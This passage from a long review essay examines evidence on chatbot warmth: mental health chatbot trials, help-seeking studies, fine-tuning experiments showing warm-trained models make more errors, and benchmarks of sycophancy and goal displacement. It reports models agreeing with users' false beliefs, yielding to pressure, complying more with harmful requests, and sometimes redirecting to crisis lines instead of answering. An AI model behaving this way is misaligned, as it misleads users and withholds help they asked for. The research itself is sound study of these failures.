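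The benefits of health chatbots can also fade quickly. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, gave 140 people in Hong Kong ten short sessions with Boon, a scripted assistant written to sound personal. After ten days, they were slightly less depressed than 145 people on a waiting list (d = .26) and took better care of themselves (d = .36). By the one-month follow-up, the differences were no longer significant. Tong and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials, which found a similar improvement in depression after eight weeks but no lasting effect at three months. Warmth probably accounts for at most part of these modest benefits.

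### CanRelax: bond, tasks and goals

If warmth causes the benefits, the users who feel the strongest bond with a chatbot should improve the most. Schläpfer and colleagues looked for this pattern among users of CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. An earlier randomised trial had found that the app reduces distress. The app's scripted coach, Lumy, holds weekly sessions, calls users by their nicknames, expresses empathy and celebrates their achievements. Users choose their exercises and set their own targets every two weeks.

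After four weeks, 117 users filled in a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. The questions about the bond referred to Lumy, while those about tasks and goals referred to the app. Users felt that Lumy cared about them, rating the bond an average of 4.04 out of 5. They rated agreement on goals 3.46 and were least positive about the exercises, rating agreement on tasks 2.79.

The researchers then measured how closely these scores were related to distress in week ten, using partial correlations to account for distress at the start, sex, age and how much people had expected the app to help. A negative correlation means that people with a better alliance tended to be less distressed later.

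| Part of the alliance | Average score (1 to 5) | Partial correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −.10 | −.27 to .09 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −.19 | −.37 to −.01 |
| Tasks | 2.79 | −.20 | −.37 to −.01 |

Agreement on goals and tasks weakly predicted lower distress. Task scores were associated with about 4% of the variation in distress that the other factors left unexplained, and bond scores with 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

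The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data don't establish that the bond matters less than tasks and goals, and it could matter more. There may also have been a ceiling effect, because at least a quarter of the users gave Lumy's bond the maximum score and the scale couldn't distinguish between them. If some of them felt mildly fond of Lumy and others depended on its messages to get through chemotherapy, they still got the same score, and a real link with distress would look weaker than it was. But bond scores varied more overall than task or goal scores did, so the ceiling might not explain the whole gap.

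Other research gives this pattern some support. Schläpfer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of online treatments with human guidance, in which agreement on tasks generally predicted outcomes better than the bond did, and studies of unguided programmes with similar findings. But the bond has a ceiling in several of those studies too.

As in research on human therapists, early improvement may have raised the alliance scores rather than the other way round, and the researchers had no measure of how much people had improved by week four. They also excluded 160 of the 277 people in the dataset because their follow-up data were missing, and people who disliked Lumy or got nothing from the app may have been more likely to stop using it.

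Even a perfect version of this analysis couldn't show what would happen if the developers made Lumy less warm, because every user had the same Lumy and differences in the bond came from the users. The study does suggest that the developers have little to gain by making Lumy kinder, since many users already gave it full marks, whereas the exercises have plenty of room for improvement.

### Experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth

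Some of the earliest attempts to directly test a warm manner used relational agents, computer characters designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with the user. The best known is the exercise coach that Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard described in 2005. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* cites research on such agents in which empathy and references to earlier conversations increased users' trust and willingness to continue. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* that relational agents strengthened the alliance with users and, in the short term, increased walking among older adults.

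Li, Liang and colleagues also cite a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor listens with empathy and helps people find their own reasons to change. Smokers' readiness and confidence to quit rose more with a version that generated reflections on what they had told it than with a version that didn't. This is more encouraging than the research on human therapists, in which empathic reflections had virtually no relation to outcomes. But feeling ready to quit is easier than quitting, and a fitting reflection also shows that the chatbot has processed what the smoker said, which may matter more than the reflection's tone.

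The researchers' own study is one of the few to vary empathy over several weeks. They used GPT-4o to build three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encourages people to be more active. They told one version not to be empathetic and let another express empathy in the model's usual way. The most empathetic version also searched each message for what clinicians call empathy opportunities, such as a user saying she could have done better, and chose a type of response that health professionals give in that situation. Each participant used all three versions for a week at a time, twice, in one of three orders. The coach checked in every 48 hours, and participants then reported their steps and how they felt about its advice.

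Participants took more steps as the weeks went by with all three versions of the coach. Average daily steps were 4,741 with the non-empathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Since every participant had a coach, the study can't show that coaching caused the rise, though some participants thought it had. One felt pressure to exercise because the chatbot would ask about it next time, which is accountability more than warmth.

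The evidence for a benefit of empathy comes from what people said they would do. Their intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the most empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one (p = .031 and p = .047). The extra growth was .011 points a day on a five-point scale, or almost half a point over six weeks. However, average intention was slightly lower with the most empathetic version (4.23 versus 4.36). The researchers compared two versions with the non-empathetic one on four outcomes. If those eight tests were independent and empathy had no effect, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be about one in three.

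The small sample makes these results very uncertain. The study began with 33 people, but the analysis covers only 13, mostly young women. With 13 people, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider large. Each average step count was uncertain by roughly 700 steps in either direction. A review that Li, Liang and colleagues cite found that activity chatbots add about 735 steps a day, so an effect of tone a fifth that size would have gone undetected. The lack of a significant difference in steps is therefore weak evidence that empathy doesn't matter.

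The dropout figures are only weak evidence in favor of empathy. Of the 18 people who left before the end, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic coach, six to the standard one and three to the most empathetic one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. When people leave early, the version they last used also depends on which one they started with.

Oddly, many participants did not notice the differences in empathy, and some even rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did detect a difference, scoring the non-empathetic coach's messages significantly lower on three measures of empathy. Li, Liang and colleagues suggest that empathy may affect people without their noticing it, much as a pleasant tone of voice does. That is possible, but if users didn't perceive the empathetic coach as any kinder,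 the study varied expressed empathy and hardly varied warmth. An experiment whose participants could tell the versions apart might get stronger results, in either direction.

The interviews suggest what those directions could be. One participant said the empathetic coach seemed to be listening, which made him more open to its suggestions, though he had at first feared that negative feedback would make the chatbot angry. Another liked the empathetic coach on ordinary days but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed. Among the 106 people who filled in the first questionnaire, most leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one, perhaps because they wanted a coach to get them moving.

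Experiments so far provide only tentative evidence that a warmer chatbot helps people change their behaviour. The evidence that it improves wellbeing is no better, since Kirk's month-long trial of relationship-seeking models found no benefit.

### Feeling heard, and learning that it was an AI

Research shows clearer effects on a more immediate outcome, whether people feel heard. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought had written it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans. But people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI, according to a USC Marshall School of Business account of the research.

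*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* discusses an experiment in which people felt equally heard by an AI and by a human when both messages were truthfully labeled. This comparison is the most relevant for assistants because people who open ChatGPT or a health app generally know they are talking to an AI. Studies that hide the source can therefore overstate what a warm assistant will achieve in practice. A message that would move someone if a friend had sent it might move her less if she knows the sender put no effort into it.

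Some benefits remain despite the label, though. *Third-party evaluators* also describes an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited about as much, emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed they were talking to a person or a chatbot. Putting feelings into words might help regardless of who is listening. If so, an assistant's warmth could help mainly by getting people to start talking.

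People can also rate a reply highly without preferring its source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports the finding in its title. One explanation is that people want the other party to care, as well as to write something caring. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to feel or to be invested in a relationship, and that earlier findings conflict on whether its support is satisfying anyway. People might rate a reply on its wording but choose a listener for other reasons, such as whether the listener has given up time for them.

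These experiments show that an AI's words can make people feel heard, and that knowing the words came from an AI weakens the effect. They don't show how much of the effect comes from a warm tone, because none of them compared warm and neutral replies from the same AI. An accurate summary of someone's problem might make them feel just as heard.

### Do chatbots lead people to other help?

A chatbot could make someone feel better but leave her worse off if she would otherwise have called a doctor. It could also persuade her to call without improving her mood much. Symptom scores over a few weeks don't distinguish these cases very well, so we need separate evidence on help-seeking.

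The largest study concerns the talking therapies that England's National Health Service (NHS) provides for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves to these services, usually through a web form. Some services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot checks whether a person is eligible, collects contact details, asks standard questions about symptoms and attaches the answers to the referral. Some of the researchers who wrote that paper developed and sell the tool.

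*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* (Johanna Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compares mental health services with and without a chatbot, using data from nearly 130,000 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at the others. The increase was larger among groups that often miss out on treatment. Referrals rose by 39% among Asian and Asian British people, by 40% among Black and Black British people, and by 179% among non-binary people, although the last figure is probably based on a small number of patients.

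This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can lead people to seek human help. The comparison with similar services over the same period makes it unlikely that a general rise in demand explains the difference. But the study wasn't randomised, so services that adopted the chatbot may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were trying to reach these groups. The study also counted referrals, which are only requests for treatment.

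The study provides little evidence that warmth was the reason. In patients' feedback, the researchers found that the main attractions for underserved groups were the chatbot's "human-free nature" and its help in recognising that they needed treatment. Someone who fears a receptionist's reaction may find it easier to describe their problem to a machine. The absence of a person seems to have been part of the appeal here, although in the experiments on feeling heard, people found a message less comforting when they knew it came from an AI. A polite and clear chatbot might have worked as well as a warm one, though a rude one would presumably still have put people off.

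*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* (Kosyluk, Baeder and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. The researchers offered American adults a chatbot called Tabatha, which gave them a standard depression questionnaire, explained the score and suggested resources ranging from self-help pages to a crisis line. Of the 222 participants, 168 completed the questionnaire. Among people in distress, the only significant predictor of using Tabatha was label avoidance, meaning the wish to avoid mental health services so as not to be labelled mentally ill.

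Kosyluk and colleagues hope that chatbots will reach people who would never go to a clinic. But the finding is also consistent with these people using a chatbot because it lets them keep avoiding clinics. Which happens depends on what they do next. Tabatha offered to message users two weeks later to ask whether they had followed up its suggestions. This is the right kind of question, but people who agree to be messaged are probably more likely than others to have acted on the suggestions.

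Chatbots may also help people stay in treatment. Im and Woo include an observational study of 244 NHS patients in group CBT, some of whom used the Limbic Care app between sessions. The app's users attended more sessions, dropped out less and had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than the other patients. People who choose to do extra work between sessions are probably more motivated to begin with, so the app doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, the chatbot's success in this use depends on people continuing to see a human.

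The Therabot trial could have been informative about help-seeking, because almost three-quarters of the users were receiving no other treatment. Some might have gained the confidence to look for a therapist, while others might have decided they no longer needed one. But the main outcomes were symptoms, therapeutic alliance, engagement and satisfaction. Therabot did support a narrow but important kind of help-seeking by offering a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected signs of suicidal thinking.

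None of these help-seeking studies varied the chatbot's tone. Habicht and colleagues compared a chatbot with a form, Kosyluk and colleagues compared chatbot users with non-users, and the Limbic Care study compared app users with other patients. These studies therefore don't show whether a warmer chatbot would have led more or fewer people to see a therapist.

Warmth could plausibly increase or reduce help-seeking. A woman grieving for her father might take a suggestion to ring her sister more seriously from an assistant that had first acknowledged his death. She might also feel that she had already talked to someone, and put off the call. A trial could test this by giving people the same advice to contact someone, in a warm or a neutral tone, and counting calls and appointments over the following months. It would also need versions of both assistants that didn't give the advice, because a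 warm tone might make people more likely to follow a suggestion to seek help but less likely to think of it themselves.

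## Tests on models: does training for warmth make answers less accurate?

To test whether warmth makes a model less accurate, researchers make a model warmer, ask the old and new versions the same questions, and count the mistakes. This requires no human participants. Most of the current argument draws on an experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Training a model to sound warmer

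Ibrahim's team used supervised fine-tuning, a common way of adapting a language model that has already been trained. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. For fine-tuning, developers collect example messages and the replies they would like the model to give. A training program feeds the model a message and the start of its example reply, checks what probability the model gave the next word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more likely. After many such adjustments, the model writes in the style of the examples even when responding to new messages. However, developers can't specify which features of the examples it should copy. If the kind replies also tend to be evasive, the model may become both kinder and more evasive.

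The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers sampled equally from six types of request, including factual, technical and creative ones, to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to be warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an early version of the study, reproduces the instructions. GPT-4o had to preserve all the facts and add little length while expressing empathy, offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings, saying "we", and writing as if to a trusted friend. For example, an instruction to add a missing bracket to some code might become "That error is so frustrating! We just need to add the missing bracket." The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewritten messages with the originals to check that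 GPT-4o had preserved the content.

The researchers fine-tuned five models, all from 2024: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models' warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the new versions were warmer.

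### How many more mistakes

Both versions of each model then answered questions from four existing tests: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and the 125 prompts in Disinfo, which checks whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like something a person would type, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample.

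The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between tests and between models. With that increase, a model that used to get 12 questions in 100 wrong would get 19 or 20 wrong.

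The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark that the user felt sad or a false belief ("I think the answer is London", after a question about the capital of France). This changed how far the warm models fell behind the originals:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (pp) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
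| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A remark about high or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but they already made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore reflect sycophancy, meaning a greater readiness to agree with the user. The rest reflects a more general decline in accuracy. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives examples of both problems. When a user claimed that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, a warm model agreed that many people believe this and mentioned declassified documents. When a user asked whether the Moon landings were real, without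 expressing a view, a warm model answered that there are "lots of differing opinions".

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with these averages, the largest of which is 12.1 points, and none of the four tests showed an average rise above 8.6. The article doesn't explain the range, which probably describes particular combinations of model, test and added sentence, because the models differed a great deal. In the article's chart of each model's accuracy loss, the scale extends to 25 points for Qwen-32b but only to 6 for GPT-4o. A range of 7 to 12 points better summarizes the typical effect.

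The press release adds to the confusion by giving the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would mean 11 wrong answers, while 10 percentage points more would mean 20. The average relative increase in mistakes was actually 60%, because many of the original error rates were low. The release also says that the chatbots became "up to 30% less accurate", which is a third quantity, the relative drop in accuracy.

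### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks. They first tested general ability, and the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would probably notice nothing wrong with most of them.

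Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Errors rose slightly as replies got shorter, by about a third of a point for every 100 characters, but adjusting for length lowered the effect of warmth training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

As the most important check, the researchers also trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

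This is strong evidence that the style of the examples mattered, but it has two weaknesses. First, cold GPT-4o was trained in smaller steps than warm GPT-4o, because its training was unstable with larger ones, so it had less opportunity to become less accurate. The other two models used identical settings for both styles. Second, cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. Being told to be direct and concise might itself improve accuracy and so account for part of the gap between warm and cold models.

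The researchers also asked three models for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it, instead of fine-tuning them. This lowered accuracy too, so the loss of accuracy isn't specific to fine-tuning. The drop reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller than with fine-tuning and varied more between models and tests.

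### Is the training data to blame?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. A model trained on long, rambling conversations may get worse at answering single factual questions, whatever the tone of those conversations, because its training doesn't match its later use. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers can't attribute the decline to warmth without also training a model on the same conversations with their tone unchanged.

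They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. Each model had a "no-tone" version, trained on ChatGPT's original replies, and a warm version, trained on replies rewritten with Ibrahim's instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed after training, for the tests that both teams used. Ibrahim's Disinfo prompts come from MASK, where one item asks for a persuasive article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. The score depends on whether the model contradicts the belief it states elsewhere.

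| Test | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, no-tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Nearly all the scores fell, but the warm versions did no worse overall than the no-tone versions. The warm version scored higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. On this evidence, the conversations themselves lowered the scores, and a researcher who had tested only the warm models would have wrongly blamed warmth.

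This is a good objection to any study without a control for fine-tuning, but Ibrahim's study had one. The cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy, so a distribution shift in the conversations can't explain why the warm models became less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained no cold models, so their experiment doesn't show whether cold models would also keep most of their accuracy in their setting.

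Both sets of results could be right, because the experiments differ in several ways that would make Shi's models easier to damage. Shi's models went through 15,870 conversations once, nearly five times as much training as Ibrahim's, which went through 1,617 conversations twice. Shi's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also double the one Ibrahim used for the models other than GPT-4o. Shi's models were all small, whereas Ibrahim's cold control covered only the three largest of the five models. The one model in Ibrahim's study that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which Shi also used. Perhaps heavy fine-tuning harms small models whatever the tone, while lighter fine-tuning harms larger ones mainly if it makes them warm.

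The no-tone replies may also have been poor training data. ChatGPT wrote them in 2023 or earlier, and models trained on an older system's replies can learn its mistakes. Rewriting could have improved some of these replies, which would give the warm versions an advantage unrelated to warmth. The missing experiment would train large models on four versions of the same replies: the originals, a neutral rewrite, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite.

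The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match with the reference answer, and they acknowledge that a paraphrase of the correct answer to a TriviaQA question can be marked wrong. Their sycophancy test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user has given a view. It had almost no room to show a decline, because the untrained models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time.

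Shi and colleagues also tested emotional messages on a second round of models, described below. Adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to a question made Llama and DeepSeek more honest on MASK, with or without warmth training. Medical reasoning usually got worse, most of all in the Llama without warmth training. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent people to crisis services instead of answering, while the warm version's fell only from 53% to 49%. So Ibrahim's finding that sadness lowers accuracy particularly in warm models did not carry over to these smaller models.

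### Matching the tone to the task

For their second round, Shi and colleagues replaced the ShareGPT conversations with 4,803 examples resembling the tests, such as maths problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. They trained one version of each model to be warm in every reply and another to adapt its tone: direct for maths and logic, firm with mistaken users, professional on medical and safety questions, and warm only when someone wanted emotional support.

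The general loss of accuracy largely disappeared. Uniformly warm models lost at most 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and several scores didn't change. This supports the view that much of the harm in the first round came from the conversations.

But uniform warmth still lowered the MASK score in all three models, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions did better in each case, with changes of −8, +20 and −6. MASK has only 125 items, so the 9-point drop could be chance, but the 23-point drop is too large for that. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that warmth is not the root cause, because uniformly warm models were still more likely to write things they had reason to think false when the mismatch in the data was mostly gone.

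However, the adaptive models differed in more than tone. A firm reply to someone who has made a mistake corrects it, so the examples may have taught the models to disagree as well as to sound firm. Adaptive training also lowered Llama's score on a programming test by 11 points, and uniform warmth matched or beat the adaptive tone on TruthfulQA and MedQA in all three models. Developers who want honesty on MASK-like requests have a reason to fit the tone to the task, but doing so may not improve performance on other tasks.

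A small experiment with another training method also suggests that training for warmth makes a model worse at some other tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies instead of copying existing conversations, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points and its maths didn't change. They ran the experiment only once, with one model.

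System prompts gave much less predictable results. Ibrahim's warm instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. In Llama-8B, they lowered medical reasoning accuracy from 43% to 22% but raised the maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped a weak model organise its work. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts preserved its accuracy but made it less empathetic than the baseline on counselling questions, where it was supposed to stay warm.

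### Why warmth and accuracy might conflict

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. First, models learn from human writing, in which people tell white lies and soften bad news to protect a relationship. Friendly language therefore tends to appear alongside accommodating content, so training a model to sound friendly may also make it more accommodating. Second, models go through preference training, a later stage in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a blunt correct one, the model learns to put harmony first, and warmth training could then strengthen the habit.

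The effects of the added sentences only partly fit the first idea. People go easier on a friend who is miserable, and sentences expressing sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models by 60%. But people also go easier on those they are close to, and sentences expressing closeness made no significant difference. The warm models also didn't become noticeably more careful when the stakes were high.

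A simpler possibility is that the rewriting taught the models more than a warm tone. GPT-4o was told to validate users' feelings and to offer "gentle comfort" with challenging information. A reply can follow those instructions without changing any facts and still put the correction later or in softer words. The 50 checked examples could easily have passed as accurate while teaching the models to avoid contradicting people. In that case, the experiment measured how much accuracy the models lost under one method of training for warmth, though many developers would come up with the same method.

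Cheung and Yang (2026) propose a testable version of this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. In most empathetic conversations, the user is pleasant and asks for something reasonable, so the kind reply is also a compliant one. A model trained on these conversations sees few examples of someone being kind while saying no. If that is the problem, adding such examples should help.

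### Teaching a model to be kind and say no

Cheung and Yang tried this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ShareGPT conversations, making the users low in the personality trait of agreeableness (sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure) and the assistant's replies warm and calming. The conversations contained no deliberately harmful requests and no explicit refusals.

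The researchers then sent the models requests that a safe assistant should refuse. In a first experiment with existing datasets, training on ordinary empathetic data had raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 75%, while training on conversations with disagreeable users had lowered it to 36%. Training on the rewritten ShareGPT conversations made all four models safer and warmer than they had been originally. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer but produced no reliable gain in warmth, so achieving both also required the calm, kind replies.

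The evidence is encouraging but thin. For Qwen, the advantage over ordinary warmth training wasn't statistically significant. Llama and Mistral ended up less warm than after ordinary warmth training, which may partly explain why they were safer. The scoring counted a reply as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase, and in the paper's example the model responds to a request for torture instructions by apologising and asking what the user has in mind. Most importantly, the study measured refusals, and a model that refuses harmful requests might still agree with a user's false claim, such as that coughing stops a heart attack.

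Cheung and Yang also looked inside the models for patterns of activity that correspond to warmth and to compliance. They expected ordinary warmth training to make the two patterns overlap more, but the patterns overlapped less after either kind of training than before. In three of the four models, the new data reduced the overlap slightly more than ordinary warmth training did. These results give the explanation little support, although the method might still work for some other reason.

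### Less flattery, more coldness

Even people find it difficult to tell warmth from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who find an AI's replies empathetic also tend to find them sycophantic, even when the model hasn't been trained for warmth. The replies may have both qualities, or the raters may be reacting to a general impression of agreeableness. A single test score can't show which explanation is right, and a model may score worse for being kind.

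*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation two scores. One records sycophancy, such as giving in to pressure without new evidence or praising someone more than they deserve. The other records failures to acknowledge the person, such as ignoring or exaggerating the feelings they have described. In the paper's running example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline, thinks the delay was deliberate and wants to file a complaint. A good reply recognises the frustration but points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. An assistant can pass on one score and fail on the other. It might say that intent is unproven but ignore the frustration, or acknowledge the frustration but agree that the delay was deliberate.

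The benchmark has 500 scenarios, in which another language model plays the user and keeps pressing over five messages. The researchers tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so these results are better evidence about today's assistants than the fine-tuning experiments are. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for sycophancy. Seven of the eight rarely failed to acknowledge the user. The exception was Grok 4.6, which was the least sycophantic model and also by far the coldest. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, and single-question tests like Ibrahim's would miss those.

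The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, by 24 to 57 percentage points, but failures of acknowledgement also rose in all eight, significantly in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its coldness rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. Measured on sycophancy alone, this would have looked like an almost complete success.

A third prompt kept the demands for accuracy but also asked for warmth in proportion to the situation and told the model to recognise what the user had disclosed. In the four models given this prompt, sycophancy fell by about half or more. It dropped from 64% to 25% in Gemini and from 27% to 8% in GPT-6-Astra, and none of the four became colder than with the ordinary prompt. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points lower with the accuracy-only prompt, so some trade-off remained. The researchers wrote the combined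 prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. But the results show that current models can be much less sycophantic without ignoring people's feelings.

### Comfort in place of an answer

A reply can also be warm, accurate and free of flattery but still not be useful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement. For example, someone who has lost her job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first. An assistant might tell her to take time to process the news and lean on her friends, but never mention unemployment benefits. To detect goal displacement, human raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is a proper answer. A sympathetic reply that also explains how to claim benefits would pass.

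Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, a hard constraint, such as an eligibility cutoff, made the obvious answer wrong, and in half of those the user was also distressed. Failure rates on these 130 ranged from zero to 37.7% (for Llama 3 8B). Newer models did far better. GPT-4o failed 17% of the time and its successor GPT-5.4 never did, while the rate for the smaller "mini" versions fell from 32.3% to 2.3%. GPT-4o was the most capable model in Ibrahim's study, so warmth training could affect its successors differently.

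GPT-4o failed in 31% of the scenarios with a constraint and a calm user, but in only 3% of those with a constraint and a distressed user. Its failures apparently came more from encouraging plans that couldn't work than from excessive sympathy. Small open models, by contrast, did worst when the user was upset.

Goal displacement also seems to be separate from sycophancy. Raters judged 80 replies to complicated questions from users who weren't pressing for agreement, and found that 28 flattered or gave in to the user and 6 missed the user's goal. Three did both, which is about what chance would produce. Removing flattery from a model therefore won't necessarily make its advice more useful.

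Further training can reduce the problem. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released a copy from each stage of training, so Ariel and Laban could see when it improved. In scenarios with both a constraint and a distressed user, it missed the goal 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then cut the rate to 13.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that preference training teaches models to value harmony over truth, so its effect may depend on what the preferred replies are like.

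The benchmark also tests for the opposite mistake, which is giving practical advice to a distressed user who only wants to be heard. In the 35 scenarios of this kind, Mistral 7B gave advice in 42% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3, which never missed the goal in the other scenarios, did so in 23%. Larger open models did only slightly better than small ones, with average rates of 26% and 32%.

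## Experiments on trust: do people accept wrong answers from a warm chatbot?

A chatbot's wrong answer does most of its harm when someone believes it. Researchers can count wrong answers by testing the model alone, but they need experiments with people to find out whether a warm tone makes people more likely to accept them.

### Six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and gave each person either a warm or a neutral chatbot to help. The chatbot answered three randomly selected questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. The researchers chose questions that chatbots and search engines tend to get wrong. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test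 in a 2001 study. Many websites credit Asian elephants, which passed five years later, and this was the chatbot's incorrect answer.

The researchers generated neutral answers with GPT-4.1 and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them, to keep the facts the same. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic together. This is flattering, but it doesn't meet the test for sycophancy that Li and colleagues propose, because the answers didn't shift towards the participant's beliefs. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. The experiment therefore compared a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one, and using a cold chatbot for comparison might have produced a larger difference.

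Participants could also look up the answers. A button on the page opened Google's results for the question, and they could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards whether they checked.

### More agreement with wrong answers, and with right ones

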